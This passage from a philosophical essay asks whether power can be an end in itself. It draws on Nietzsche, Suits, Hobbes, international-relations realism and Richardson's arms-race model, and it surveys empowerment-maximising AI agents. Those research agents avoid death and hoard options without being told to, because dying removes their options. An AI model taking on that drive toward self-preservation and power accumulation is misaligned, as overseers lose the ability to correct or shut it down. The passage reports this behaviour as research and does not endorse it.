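Now suppose that the agent cares only about the level of power at which it finally settles, and that it must stop growing to settle. If a final effort in year 10 could close the gap completely, the best plan would be to make that effort and stop. But if the agent can close only half of the remaining gap each year, it has no best plan. Stopping in year 10 leaves it with 0.9990 and stopping in year 11 leaves it with 0.9995, and waiting one more year before stopping is always better. Never stopping doesn't solve the problem, because the agent would never settle.

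The mathematical reason is that a continuous function is certain to reach a maximum only on a set that is closed and bounded. The levels 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on are bounded, but the set is not closed, because it leaves out 1, the number they approach.

An agent in this position has consistent preferences, since it can compare any two plans without contradicting itself, but it can't follow the instruction "choose the best plan". It could follow a more modest instruction, such as "choose a plan that no other plan beats by more than 0.001", which stopping in year 10 would satisfy. There would also be a best plan if the agent ran a 1% risk of losing everything in each year before it stopped. Year 6 would then be the best time to stop, with an expected power of 0.927, against 0.921 for year 5 and 0.925 for year 7.

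### Counting gains but not losses

An agent that wants to keep gaining power might measure its success by adding up its gains and ignoring its losses. In the model, its gains can never total more than 1 if it keeps the power it has. But if it can give up all its power at the start of each year, it can gain 0.5 every year, or 10 over twenty years. Waiting longer before starting again would be worse, since a two-year cycle averages only 0.375 a year. An agent that seemed devoted to power would therefore never hold more than half of the power available.

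The obvious way to repair a rule that counts only gains is to subtract losses, but this removes the wish to be always gaining. Gains minus losses always equal the final level minus the starting level, so the agent would care only about where it ended up. Someone who feels that winning back a lost kingdom is worth something, though less than winning a new one, needs a rule between these two, and has to say what repeating an achievement is worth, as readers of Nietzsche have tried to do. O'Brien comes close to counting only gains when he gives Winston years of secret rebellion so that the Party can have the satisfaction of crushing it.

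### Agents built to maximise empowerment

Computer scientists have built agents whose only goal is something very like power. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, complained that designers had to invent and adjust a new utility function for every task, and proposed a general one called empowerment. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) introduces the idea with the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even if they have no bottle to open now.

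An agent's empowerment measures how much its possible actions can affect what it will later observe. Let *A* stand for the next *n* actions and *S* for what the agent's sensors register afterwards. Then

empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*), where *I*(*A*; *S*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S*|*A*)

Here *H*(*S*) is the uncertainty about the later observation, in bits, and *H*(*S*|*A*) is the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known. The difference is the information the actions carry about that observation. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, so it doesn't depend on what the agent actually does. Gusts of wind that blow the agent about make its future less certain, but they add just as much uncertainty when its actions are known, so they don't increase its empowerment.

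If each sequence of actions has one definite result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. An agent that can switch a lamp on or off and see the result has one bit of empowerment. A blindfold would reduce this to zero, although the lamp would still work. Empowerment is therefore a little narrower than power in the sense of being able to bring about outcomes, because the agent must also be able to notice them.

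Empowerment has a ceiling of *n*·log₂(number of actions). An agent with five possible actions per step has 5ⁿ sequences of *n* steps, and it cannot produce more different results than it has sequences. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) give the same limit in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* for an agent that can adjust its later actions to what it has seen. They also note that the maximum in the formula always exists, because the set of ways to choose actions is closed and bounded. A world with finitely many states therefore has a most empowered state among those the agent can reach, so an agent that wants only to get there has a best plan.

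The limit may not hold if actions and positions can vary continuously. A perfect sensor could register infinitely small differences, and each would count as a separate result. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) adds noise to the agent's sensor partly to keep its empowerment finite.

### A grid of 25 cells

In one example, an agent on a 5×5 grid can move to any of the four neighbouring cells or stay where it is. It looks two steps ahead, so it has 25 possible sequences of moves, and the ceiling is 2·log₂5, or 4.64 bits. But many sequences end in the same cell (going north and then south has the same result as staying put), so the agent can reach fewer than 25 cells. From the centre it can reach 13, which gives it 3.70 bits. From a corner it can reach only 6, which gives it 2.58 bits. The table gives the number for every cell.

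| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Row 2 | 8 | 11 | 12 | 11 | 8 |
| Row 3 | 9 | 12 | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| Row 4 | 8 | 11 | 12 | 11 | 8 |
| Row 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 6 |

*Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) describes the usual strategy, in which an agent calculates the empowerment of each possible next state and moves to the one with the highest. With this strategy, an agent that starts in a corner can reach 6 cells at first, then 8, 11, 12 and finally 13, when it arrives at the centre after four moves. All the neighbouring cells have lower empowerment, so it stays there for good.

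Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count whole paths instead of end points. All 25 sequences from the centre trace different paths, so by their measure an agent there has 4.64 bits, the most it can have, rather than almost one bit less. It would still choose the same cell.

*Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) points out that an agent following this strategy gains power only until it reaches a local maximum, which may not be the most it could have. If a long corridor connected a small room to a large one, an agent in the small room would settle in the middle of that room and never set out for the large one, because the corridor offers fewer options. A provincial governor makes the same choice by refusing to resign and run for president, because that would mean giving up power first.

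### What the agents did

In an early experiment, Klyubin and his co-authors put an agent in a 10×10 maze and calculated its empowerment five steps ahead. Salge and colleagues report values from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) to 5.52 bits (46 cells). The most empowered cells also tended to be closest on average to all the others, so the agent could learn something about the whole maze by looking only a few steps ahead. Looking one step ahead is not enough, because a prisoner whose walls are a step away would then be as empowered as someone in an open field.

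In a second experiment, a box sat in the middle of an open grid. When the agent could push the box and see where it was, empowerment was highest near the box, because moving it created new situations. When the agent could push the box but not see it, empowerment was the same in every cell. When the box could not be moved, empowerment was lower in the cells around it, whether or not the agent could see it, because the box blocked the agent's movement.

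The best-known test is pole-balancing. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, simulated a cart with a pole hinged to its top. At each step the agent could push the cart either way with a fixed force, and it looked ten steps ahead, which gave it 1,024 possible sequences. It observed only the pole's angle, divided into 101 intervals. The agent had no instruction to keep the pole up, but it balanced the pole by choosing whichever push led to the state with the higher expected empowerment.

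This is because the agent can send a nearly upright pole in many directions by pushing the cart, whereas a pole that has leaned too far will fall whatever the agent does. Some states in which the pole leaned to one side while swinging back towards the middle had 0.07 bits more empowerment than the upright position. The agent could not reach these states by its own actions, so it kept the pole in the most empowered position it could maintain.

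Later agents changed their surroundings as well as their position. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), an agent in a world of blocks and lava avoided death and built a bridge without being told to do either. Death is the worst outcome for such an agent because it leaves no options. An agent that pursues only power therefore tries to survive, even without survival as a separate goal.

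These programs answer the objection that power for its own sake is too empty a goal to act on, because each agent had a definite quantity to maximise and pursued it sensibly. They don't prove that anything can want power in the way O'Brien does.

### The tragedy of the Greek gods

If the agent on the 5×5 grid looks eight steps ahead, it can reach every cell from every other. All 25 cells then have the same empowerment, log₂25 or 4.64 bits, so the agent has no reason to prefer any cell to any other. This is the most empowerment the grid allows. Eight steps would allow 18.6 bits if every sequence of actions led to a different result, but the grid has only 25 cells.

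Salge and colleagues call this problem the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". No difference in the world matters to an agent that knows everything and can do everything. Like the gods who took sides in the Trojan War, such an agent can do something meaningful only by acting through figures with limited knowledge and power. A programmer can solve this by giving the agent less foresight or weaker senses, though how much to limit them was still an open question when Salge and colleagues wrote.

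But an agent in this position still has some preferences. Suppose one corner of the grid is a pit from which it can never escape. The other 24 cells still have 4.64 bits each, because the agent can reach every cell from any of them, while the pit has zero. The agent would be indifferent among those 24 cells but would avoid the pit. It would have no preferences only in a world where it could never lose power.

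### Power that the agent never uses

The standard complaint about these agents is that they hoard power without using it. The agent in the centre of the grid can reach 13 cells, including its own, but visits none of the other 12. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that the agent only calculates how it *could* affect the world and does not act on that potential. Like the agent with absolute power over the empty plot, it is also indifferent between states that offer equal power. It would not prefer a kingdom whose people were prosperous to one whose people were starving if both offered the same power.

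The agent's designers had a reason for making it seek empowerment that the agent itself lacks. Salge and colleagues treat empowerment as a stand-in for preparedness, and preparedness as a stand-in for evolutionary fitness. An animal that keeps its options open will probably find a use for some of them. But an agent with no other goals prepares for needs it will never have.

The options are not necessarily worth having, either. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that an assistant trying to maximise a person's empowerment may choose badly. For example, one control panel might have a dial with a thousand settings that affect nothing the person cares about, while another has four buttons, one for each of her four possible goals. The dial offers almost 10 bits of empowerment and the buttons offer 2, so the assistant would give her the dial. When the researchers compared empowerment with a measure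 of how likely people are to attain their goals, across randomly generated environments, the two were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time.

The measure based on goals also has a maximum, which a person reaches when she could be certain of attaining any goal on the list. This is close to absolute power, and seems more sensible to want than a thousand useless settings. But someone has to choose the goals on the list, and an agent that wants only power has no goal of its own to add except power.

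A different design avoids hoarding by making the use of options the goal. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) describes an agent that tries to keep its future actions as varied as possible. In open space it wanders at random. The researchers also tested it in four rooms with four food sources, where every step cost energy and it had to eat to keep moving. It covered much of the available space without being rewarded for anything it found there. This agent uses its abilities, but a critic could still ask what it uses them for, and seems to want the agent to care about something else.

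An agent can give up some power and still want power for its own sake. *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* (2019) describes agents on a 16×16 grid that can value both empowerment and a reward in one corner, with the designer choosing how much weight each gets. If the reward has enough weight, the agent gives up some of its options to collect it. People who enjoy having power but also have other aims presumably do the same.

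Defenders of power as an end can accept most of this. An agent that wants only power is extremely narrow but coherent. It ranks states consistently, knows how to get from a corner to the centre, and has a reason to stay there. Insisting that it must use its power for something assumes that power is a means, which is the point in dispute. Holding power can also require continual action. The pole never stays upright by itself, so the agent that balances it has to keep pushing the cart as long as it runs. A ruler whose position is equally unstable will also have to keep acting to hold it.

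Whether the agent has anything worth having is harder to establish. Nobody thinks the program is better off when the pole is upright. The best evidence that power can be good to have even when it isn't used comes from ordinary human preferences. A woman who plans to spend the evening at home would rather have her front door unlocked than locked from the outside, even if she is certain she won't go out. She seems to value being able to leave, whether or not she does.

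Those who think that power is only a means could reply that she is never really that certain. It may also be that part of what she values is that nobody else controls her. She would probably mind much less if a snowdrift blocked the door than if a neighbour had locked it, although she could not leave in either case. To avoid being controlled, she needs enough power to be left alone, but it does not follow that more would be better, or that holding all the power there is would be good in any way.

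## The view that power lies in overcoming resistance

As a young man, the French novelist Stendhal spent three years longing to go to Paris and study mathematics. When he got there, Paris bored him. In *The Life of Henry Brulard*, an autobiography under an invented name, he recalls wondering where happiness was, and sometimes whether there was any on earth.

Reginster (2007), in *Nietzsche's New Happiness*, points out that Stendhal's dissatisfaction is stranger than that of people who want something they can always have more of. A collector who could always buy another painting has an obvious reason to feel unfinished, whereas Stendhal already had what he wanted, which was to be in Paris.

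Someone who wants power starts out like the collector, and it is easy to see why a governor would rather be president. Once he had all the power there was, he would be more like Stendhal. If he still felt that something was missing, it could not be more power.

An unacknowledged desire for something else probably doesn't explain Stendhal's boredom. Reginster gives the example of a man whose intellectual achievements disappoint him because he had hoped, without admitting it to himself, that they would impress an indifferent father. That man lacks something definite, even if he can't say what it is, whereas a bored person lacks nothing in particular. And if Stendhal had merely wanted the wrong thing, he would have had no reason to doubt that anything could make him happy.

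### Boredom as a desire to desire

The German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer thought that we call things good because we want them, rather than wanting them because they are good. Water appeals to a thirsty man only until he has drunk enough. If all desires are like thirst, no possession can please anyone for long.

However, this explains only why the pleasure fades, not why boredom follows, since a man who has drunk his fill might simply be content. Reginster finds the missing step in Schopenhauer's remark that boredom is an empty longing for a new desire. The man wants water, but he also wants to have something to want. Thirst satisfies this second desire until he drinks, and then he is bored because he has nothing to desire.

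It follows that nobody can have everything he wants. People suffer from lacking things, and if they lack nothing they suffer from boredom. Schopenhauer compared life to a pendulum swinging between pain and boredom, and repeated the joke that people had put all the torments in hell and had only boredom left for heaven. His remedy was to give up desire altogether, though he admitted that the result was happiness only in a figurative sense.

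Reginster thinks this account needs three corrections. First, boredom must come from a lack of things to do rather than a lack of things to desire. Prisoners badly want to get out, but they get bored because they can do nothing about it. Schopenhauer himself mentions the penitentiaries of Philadelphia, where loneliness and idleness drove convicts to suicide. Second, easy work is boring too, so a bored person wants a challenging activity. Third, if that is right, people can also get bored with things that are good in themselves. A mathematician may tire of a theorem she has proved without thinking any less of it, because there is nothing left for her to do.

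The last correction matters most for someone who wants to hold power. Even if power is good to have whether or not anyone uses it, a ruler who had all of it might still be bored. On Reginster's account, this boredom comes from the ruler's own desires, so a better world would not help. Schopenhauer would instead have blamed the world for having nothing better to offer.

### A desire that needs another desire

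Nietzsche read Schopenhauer closely, and Reginster argues that Nietzsche's "will to power" is this desire for challenging activity, rather than the desire to dominate that many readers have taken it to be. Domination does not always require overcoming resistance, since Nietzsche thought that some people want a master and would not resist one. A ruler who only wants control should be pleased to get it without a fight. He might put up with enemies, but he would not look for them, whereas Nietzsche writes of "a thirst for enemies and resistances and triumphs".

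Reginster concludes that the will to power is a desire for the activity of overcoming resistance. It is not a desire for the peace that follows victory. Nor is it a desire for endless frustration, because Nietzsche associates it with growth, which requires some success.

This desire has no content on its own. A locked door is not an obstacle to someone who wants to stay indoors. To overcome resistance, an agent must therefore want something other than power. For this reason Reginster calls the will to power a second-order desire, meaning a desire that involves another desire. An agent that wanted only power in this sense could never get any, because it would meet no resistance. This is close to the conclusion of the circularity argument, but it is not a problem here, since it only means that the agent needs another aim too.

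Reginster gives three conditions for satisfying the will to power:

- The agent wants some definite thing.
- Something resists its efforts to get that thing.
- The agent succeeds in overcoming the resistance.

When the agent succeeds, the resistance is gone, so the agent no longer meets the second condition. Satisfying the will to power therefore ends the satisfaction. Reginster calls this the paradox of the will to power.

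His example is the player of a competitive game. Suppose a woman plays tennis because she loves the contest. She is not really playing unless she tries to win, but winning ends the contest she came for. Losing would be no better, because she would not have overcome anything. She also wants an opponent who could beat her, even though she is trying to win.

But the tennis player gets what she wants for as long as the match lasts, so her desire does not defeat itself the way trying hard to fall asleep does. She can't have fulfilment, in the sense of having nothing left to want, because after one match she needs another. Nietzsche counted the feeling that a resistance is giving way as a new kind of happiness, and he did not think it worse than contentment. It includes some suffering, which Schopenhauer had defined as what we feel when an obstacle stands between us and our goal. A person who wants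 obstacles therefore wants some suffering too.

Reginster adds that people seem to value achievements partly for their difficulty, citing research on happiness by the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi. This makes it plausible that many people want challenges, but it would not show that they want nothing more than that.

### Whether doing it again counts

Reginster says that an agent can't keep overcoming resistance by undoing what it has achieved and doing it again, because it has already overcome that resistance. For example, going back over a solved problem is not solving it, and nobody can discover the same island twice. The agent needs new challenges, and perhaps greater ones.

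This is convincing for discoveries, since someone who has solved a puzzle knows the answer, but it is less convincing for tennis. If the player beats the same opponent again next week, she has still overcome real resistance, because her opponent could have won. Doing the same thing again seems to count as overcoming resistance as long as something still resists the agent.

The same test applies to a king who gives up a province to reconquer it. He faces real resistance if its people fight in earnest to stay free, but not if he orders his own garrison to put up a show of defending it. An agent that gave up its power every January could therefore satisfy a will to power by winning it back, but only if it might fail.

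It also matters whether each challenge must be harder than the last. Nietzsche often speaks of growth and of self-overcoming, which Reginster takes to mean surpassing one's present level of achievement. If every challenge had to be harder by some definite amount, a limited agent would eventually meet one it could not beat, much as the always-gaining agent in the half-the-gap model ran out of gains large enough to count. But if a challenge only has to be real, a tennis player can keep going as long as she can find good opponents.

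### Whether this is still power

Reginster developed this reading in his book *The Affirmation of Life*. In 2012 the *Journal of Nietzsche Studies* published critical articles by Ivan Soll, Nadeem Hussain and Maudemarie Clark on the book, along with Reginster's reply.

Soll objects that power is a capacity, not an activity. People express it in activities, but they could also have expressed it in other ways. Soll says that if Nietzsche had thought power was the activity itself, he would seem not to understand what power is. Reginster had already argued in his earlier paper against reading Nietzsche's power as a capacity. People who overcome strong resistance usually become more capable, but he thinks this is a result of pursuing power, not what the pursuit consists of.

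Krch (2014), in *Nietzsche's Account of Human Excellence*, defends the view differently, by pointing to a passage in *Beyond Good and Evil* where Nietzsche writes that a living thing seeks above all to discharge its strength. Krch takes strength to be the ability to overcome resistance, so discharging it means overcoming resistance. He thinks Nietzsche used the word "power" so strangely because he did not believe in a doer behind the deed. Lightning is nothing more than its flash, though we say that lightning flashes, as if it were a separate thing that did the flashing. Similarly, Nietzsche thought there was no strong man apart from his strong actions, so a man could not have strength without using it.

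Nietzsche may well have held this view, but it is hard to believe. It implies that an emperor who could destroy a city with one order would have no power until he gave the order, and that Tarsney's absolute power would not exist.

Soll therefore seems right about the word "power", but his objection does not show that nobody wants the activity Reginster describes. If power is a capacity, the will to power is a desire to use that capacity against something that resists, and an agent with this desire can have too much power for its own good.

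Krch accepts Reginster's conclusion but finds his evidence weak. Reginster relies mainly on an unpublished note in which Nietzsche says all growth is a striving against something that resists, and living things must therefore want something other than happiness. But a person may fight through resistance only to get what lies behind it. Epicurus, who thought people pursue pleasure above all, could explain that they accept pain because it often brings greater pleasure later.

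Hussain (2012), in *Metaethics and Nihilism in Reginster's The Affirmation of Life*, questions whether desiring power makes it valuable. He quotes Reginster's suggestion that something can be valuable for a person only if she is able to care about it, and that since human beings do desire power, power is a good. Hussain replies that this mistakes a necessary condition for a sufficient one. If he is right, proving that everyone wants resistance to overcome would not show that overcoming it is valuable.

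Clark (2012), in *Suffering and the Affirmation of Life*, asks how much of Schopenhauer's view Nietzsche kept. She also rejects Reginster's claim that the condemnation of suffering led to nihilism, and doubts that his account of affirming life fits with the will to power. These are mostly questions about Nietzsche, and the tennis player would face the same problem whatever he thought.

On another reading of Nietzsche, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche*, power is a constant striving for greater power, and it counts as power only while it maintains itself against other powers and tries to overcome them. The greatest possible power would then be a contradiction. An agent that had reached the limit would have nothing left to strive for, so what it had would not be power.

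Miyasaki (2013), in *The Will to Power as Naturalist Critical Ontology*, argues that the will to power tends toward the activity of resistance as such, not toward overcoming resistance or accumulating power. This removes the paradox, because success is no longer required. Two evenly matched wrestlers could stay locked together forever without losing what they had. But Miyasaki is describing how events in general unfold, and denies that the will to power is a theory of desires. A permanent deadlock has little appeal as something for a person to want. Reginster's version, in which the wrestler also wants to win, seems much closer to what people who like a struggle are after.

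### When nothing resists

Suppose an agent with absolute power over the empty plot wants a park there. The agent has a definite aim and is certain to succeed, so if resistance involves some risk of failure, the agent meets no resistance. If the agent has a will to power, getting the park does nothing to satisfy that will.

A small model shows that the problem begins long before the agent reaches the limit on power. Let *p* be the agent's chance of winning a contest. Suppose that a win is worth more the less likely it was, so that its value is 1 − *p*, and that a loss is worth nothing. The agent's expected satisfaction is then *p*(1 − *p*).

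| Chance of winning | Value of a win | Expected satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

At first this agent has good reason to become more powerful, because its satisfaction grows as its chance of winning rises from 10% to 50%. After that, each further gain in power reduces its satisfaction, unless it can find stronger opponents. An agent that wins 90% of the time is no more satisfied than one that wins 10% of the time, and a ruler with no rivals left gets the least satisfaction.

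The exact numbers depend on the formula, but other formulas would have much the same effect if they give no value to a win the agent was certain of. One might object that a certain win can still have value because it can take effort. Carrying a heavy stone up a hill is hard work even for someone who is certain to get it there. If effort counts as resistance, an agent at the ceiling could still meet resistance, as long as it had no easier way of moving the stone. But an agent that can bring about anything will often have an easier way, so it would have to choose the hard one.

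A strong chess player who wants a good game against a weak one can play without her queen. An agent with absolute power could do something similar, because it can bring about any lottery, including an even chance of winning and losing. It can't guarantee that it will win a contest it might lose, but nothing else could either, so this doesn't limit its power.

Tossing a coin would not be enough, however, because an agent that calls heads and gets it has been lucky but has not overcome anything. The result has to depend on how well the agent plays, so it must forbid itself some of the things it could do and then try hard within those rules.

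### Games in Utopia

The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could walk to the hole and drop the ball in, but he accepts the rule that he must use clubs because without it there would be no golf.

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Suits imagined people who had nothing left to achieve. The main speaker is the grasshopper of Aesop's fable, who played all summer while the ants worked. He describes a Utopia in which machines provide any object people wish for, medicine has cured their psychological troubles, and computers hold all knowledge. The Grasshopper argues that people there could do nothing worthwhile except play games.

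Two of the inhabitants are dissatisfied. John Striver wants to work, so he builds a house himself, although he could have had one by wishing for it. William Seeker wants to investigate nature, so he declines to look up the answers the computers already have, like someone who does a crossword without looking at the printed solution. Both men have invented games. Seeker doesn't yet know the answers, so he is not repeating problems he has already solved, which Reginster would say does not count.

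Whether this would satisfy a will to power depends on whether Striver really wants the house. Reginster requires a definite aim that the agent actually has, but Striver wants to build mainly because he wants something to do. If he only pretends to want the house, nothing resists him, because he would lose nothing by giving up.

C. Thi Nguyen's account of games suggests that he need not be pretending. *Games: Agency as Art* (2020) distinguishes people who play in order to win from "striving players", who try to win in order to have the struggle. A striving player reverses the ordinary relation between means and ends by taking up an end for the sake of the means. She makes herself care about winning for an hour and then stops caring.

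Nguyen argues that people can really want to achieve an aim they took on for the sake of something else. His examples are what he calls stupid games, such as Twister, in which players twist themselves into awkward positions until someone falls over. Falling is the fun part, but only if the players are trying to stay up, so falling on purpose spoils the game. A player who cared only about winning would not enjoy losing. So the players must really want to stay up, even though they took on that aim for the sake of the fun.

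This is a good argument that people can take up real aims on purpose. Reginster can hardly object, since his own example is a game, and he says that when we are bored we want our desires to give us something to do. He requires the agent to have an aim but does not say where the aim must come from. Striver can therefore satisfy a will to power in Utopia by Reginster's three conditions, and so could an agent at the ceiling if it could care about an aim in this way. Some agents might not be able to. Nguyen's players get absorbed and stop thinking about why they started, and a mind that was always aware of its reasons might find this difficult.

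An agent can be playing a real game even if it could break its own rules whenever it liked. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but that would not be winning at golf. Similarly, the agent could have any result it wanted except a fair win that it had not earned.

A harder objection is that nothing is at stake in Utopia's games. A doctor looking for a vaccine may love the search, but she also wants the vaccine because people are dying, and it is still valuable once the search is over. In Utopia nobody needs a vaccine. If the will to power can be satisfied only by pursuing aims that matter apart from the struggle, games cannot satisfy it, and reaching the limit on power would end its satisfaction for good.

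Reginster's three conditions do not require this. Still, people who long for a challenge often seem to want one that matters. Nietzsche's favourite comparison was with explorers who risk shipwreck, and they would probably not have been content to sail somewhere small and safe.

One possible response is to make the aims feel as if they mattered. Hussain thinks Nietzsche wanted people to create "honest illusions" of value, which he distinguishes from pretending. Someone explaining cricket at dinner may pretend the salt shaker is the batsman, but it still looks like a salt shaker. By contrast, a fork in a glass of water looks bent even to people who know it is straight. Hussain is not writing about games, but a player in the middle of a close match is rather like the person looking at the fork, because the result seems to matter enormously even though she knows it does not.

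Suits's Utopians find another solution. The Grasshopper has a vision in which people like Striver and Seeker decide that a life of mere games is hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that houses built by hand are better than houses made by machines, and that solved problems need solving again. They convince others and eventually ban the computers. In time everyone forgets that carpentry and science were ever games and believes that mankind needs them to survive. By then the belief is true, because people have given up the power that made the work unnecessary. An agent that wanted only to hold as much power as possible would never do this, but it might be the best move available to an agent with a will to power.

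## The view that rivalry keeps the pursuit of power going

The people in Suits's Utopia have to invent obstacles, but Hobbes thought that in ordinary life other people supply plenty. In chapter 11 of *Leviathan*, he says that all mankind has "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power, that ceaseth only in death".

Hobbes argues that even people who are not insatiable have to seek more power. Some people do hope for greater delights than they have had, and some cannot be content with moderate power. But even a man who could be content with it has to seek more, because otherwise he cannot be sure of keeping what he has. Two chapters later, Hobbes gives the example of someone who plants, sows and builds in a good spot. Others will probably join forces to take it from him. To be safe, he needs a wall, some allies and perhaps the hill that overlooks his fields. Once he holds the hill,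 the family on the other side has reason to worry about him.

If Hobbes is right, people could pursue power all their lives without any of them wanting it for its own sake. A lifelong pursuit is therefore poor evidence that anyone wants power for its own sake. His account also complicates Aristotle's claim that people pursue a means only as far as the end requires. The farmer's end is modest and never changes, but it requires more power whenever his neighbours grow stronger.

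Hobbes thinks that pleasure drives people as well as fear. He says that people who want something they cannot all have become enemies mainly to preserve themselves, but sometimes for pleasure alone ("delectation only"). A few people who enjoy conquest are enough to make everyone else seek power too, because those who would be content with modest bounds could not survive for long only by defending themselves. Merely suspecting their neighbours of enjoying conquest may be enough to make people seek power.

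Hobbes says that kings, who have the greatest power, try to secure it at home by laws and abroad by wars. Once they have done so, he expects them to want something new, such as fame from new conquests, ease and sensual pleasure, or admiration for their skill in some art. Only those who want fame from conquest need more power. Those who want ease are doing what Cineas recommended to Pyrrhus. So Hobbes thinks that a king who made himself safe might well stop seeking power. The king would still want other things, because Hobbes denies that any final aim could leave a living person with nothing more to desire.

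### Three theories of what states want

Hobbes's remedy for the farmer and his neighbours is a government strong enough to protect them all. States have no such government above them, a condition that scholars of international relations call anarchy. Three well-known theories differ on how much power a state wants under anarchy.

Hans Morgenthau, a German-born scholar who taught in the United States, traced the struggle for power to human nature. Rösch (2014), in *Pouvoir, Puissance, and Politics*, finds this idea in a 1930 manuscript in which Morgenthau distinguished a drive to stay alive from a drive to prove oneself. He thought the desire for power comes from the second drive. This desire concerns a person's position among other people and begins once his survival is secure. Poets and scholars also have the drive to prove themselves, but it becomes political only when they try to master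 other people rather than words or facts. People who rule nobody can still satisfy it a little by identifying with a powerful state.

Morgenthau thought this drive had no limit. His examples, which all ended badly, included Faust's thirst for knowledge, Don Juan's love affairs and the empires of Alexander and Napoleon. He also thought that difficult challenges gave the most pleasure, which is close to Reginster's reading of Nietzsche, whom Morgenthau admired. Morgenthau wrote to a journal to object when the British scholar Martin Wight compared him with Hobbes. He had a point, because his conqueror, unlike Hobbes's farmer, need not be afraid.

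Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, explained states' pursuit of power without appealing to human nature. Snyder (2002), in *Mearsheimer's World*, quotes his view that states want above all to keep their position, and that they "balance power rather than maximize it". A state needs only an "appropriate" amount of power for its security. If it tries to get much more, it frightens other states into allying against it and may end up less safe.

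John Mearsheimer, whose main book on the subject appeared in 2001, agrees with Waltz that states want security but denies that a moderate amount of power can provide it. According to Gowan's *A Calculus of Power*, he argues that no state can know how large a lead over its neighbours would be safe, or predict how strong they will be in ten or twenty years. In his view, the only reliable protection is to dominate them, and until a state does so there is "no resting-place". He still expects states to wait when they would lose too much by attacking.

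Morgenthau, Waltz and Mearsheimer would expect different things of a state that has just become the only great power on its continent. Morgenthau would expect its leaders to look for something else to conquer, since no position satisfies the drive for power. Waltz would be surprised that it got so far without provoking an alliance, and would expect it to concentrate on keeping its position. Mearsheimer thinks it would stop expanding, because armies cannot easily cross oceans to conquer another great power. He makes an exception for the rare state that could destroy its rivals with nuclear weapons without fear of retaliation.

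Mearsheimer describes a state that dominates its region as a defender of the status quo. As Snyder explains, such a state still tries to stop any other state from dominating a region of its own, preferably by keeping two great powers there busy with each other. Mearsheimer's only modern example is the United States. *Offensive Realism* (2002), a review in the magazine America, reports that he therefore wanted it to do everything in its power to slow China's rise. It also reports that he thought Germany might well become a potential master of Europe after an American withdrawal. His forecast of rivalry with China has held up much better than his forecast about Germany.

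### How much security is enough

Waltz and Mearsheimer start from nearly the same assumptions. Both think that states want to survive, that no higher government protects them, and that they cannot be sure of one another's intentions. Snyder is puzzled that they reach such different conclusions, and suggests that Mearsheimer assumes, without saying so, that states place a very high value on security.

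Suppose a state has a 50% chance of getting through the next twenty years without a serious attack, and each unit of power it gains halves the remaining danger. The first unit raises its chance to 75%, the second to 87.5%, the third to about 94%, the fourth to 97% and the fifth to just over 98%. The state stops after three units if it requires each one to add at least five percentage points, after five if it requires only one point, and never if it insists on complete safety.

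Waltz's states are like the first of these. Mearsheimer's are closer to the third, which Snyder compares to the political scientist Arnold Wolfers's "hysterical Caesars", rulers who chase absolute security because they are haunted by fear. Mearsheimer could reply that the example gives the state information it would never have, since nobody can tell a president whether her chance of peace is 70% or 94%. That is fair, but uncertainty alone does not justify always seeking more power. A family that does not know how likely its house is to burn down still limits how much insurance it buys.

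The state in the example also faces a fixed danger, whereas a real state's neighbours respond to what it buys. The political scientist John Herz called this the security dilemma in 1950. Each state arms to protect itself from the others, which makes the others less secure, so they arm too. This can happen even if no state wants to attack another.

### An arms race

The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker who had driven ambulances in the First World War, described such races with a pair of equations. Let *x* and *y* be the arms that two countries hold. Then

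- rate of change of *x* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*
- rate of change of *y* = *kx* − *ay* + *g*

Each country arms in response to its rival's arms (at rate *k*), cuts back because its own arms are expensive (at rate *a*), and has a fixed grievance *g* that makes it want some arms whatever its rival does. If *a* is 1 and *g* is 10, each country moves towards a target of *k* times its rival's arms, plus 10. If *k* is 0.8, for example, the target is four-fifths of its rival's arms, plus 10.

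When both countries hold the same amount, they stop arming at *g*/(*a* − *k*), as long as *k* is less than *a*. The table shows what happens if both start with nothing.

| *k* | Arms of each after 2 years | After 10 years | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 16 | 43 | 50 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 79 | 200 |
| 1 | 20 | 100 | none |
| 1.1 | 22 | 172 | none |

A slightly stronger reaction greatly raises the final level. Increasing *k* from 0.8 to 0.95 quadruples it, and at 1 or above the race continues until one country runs out of money, steel or soldiers. Yet the four races look much alike after two years, so an observer who saw two countries arming at that stage could not tell whether they would ever be satisfied.

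The value of *k* also distinguishes two reasons for wanting power. A country that wants only to be safe might settle for less than its rival has, since defending a border is usually easier than crossing one. Its *k* is then below 1. But if each country insists on having 10% more than the other, *k* is 1.1 and they cannot both succeed. If each can have at most 300 units, both would reach that limit after about fourteen years, and neither would have gained on the other.

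Richardson did not think arms races had to go this way. He said his equations describe what people would do if they did not stop to think.

### A contest for a fixed prize

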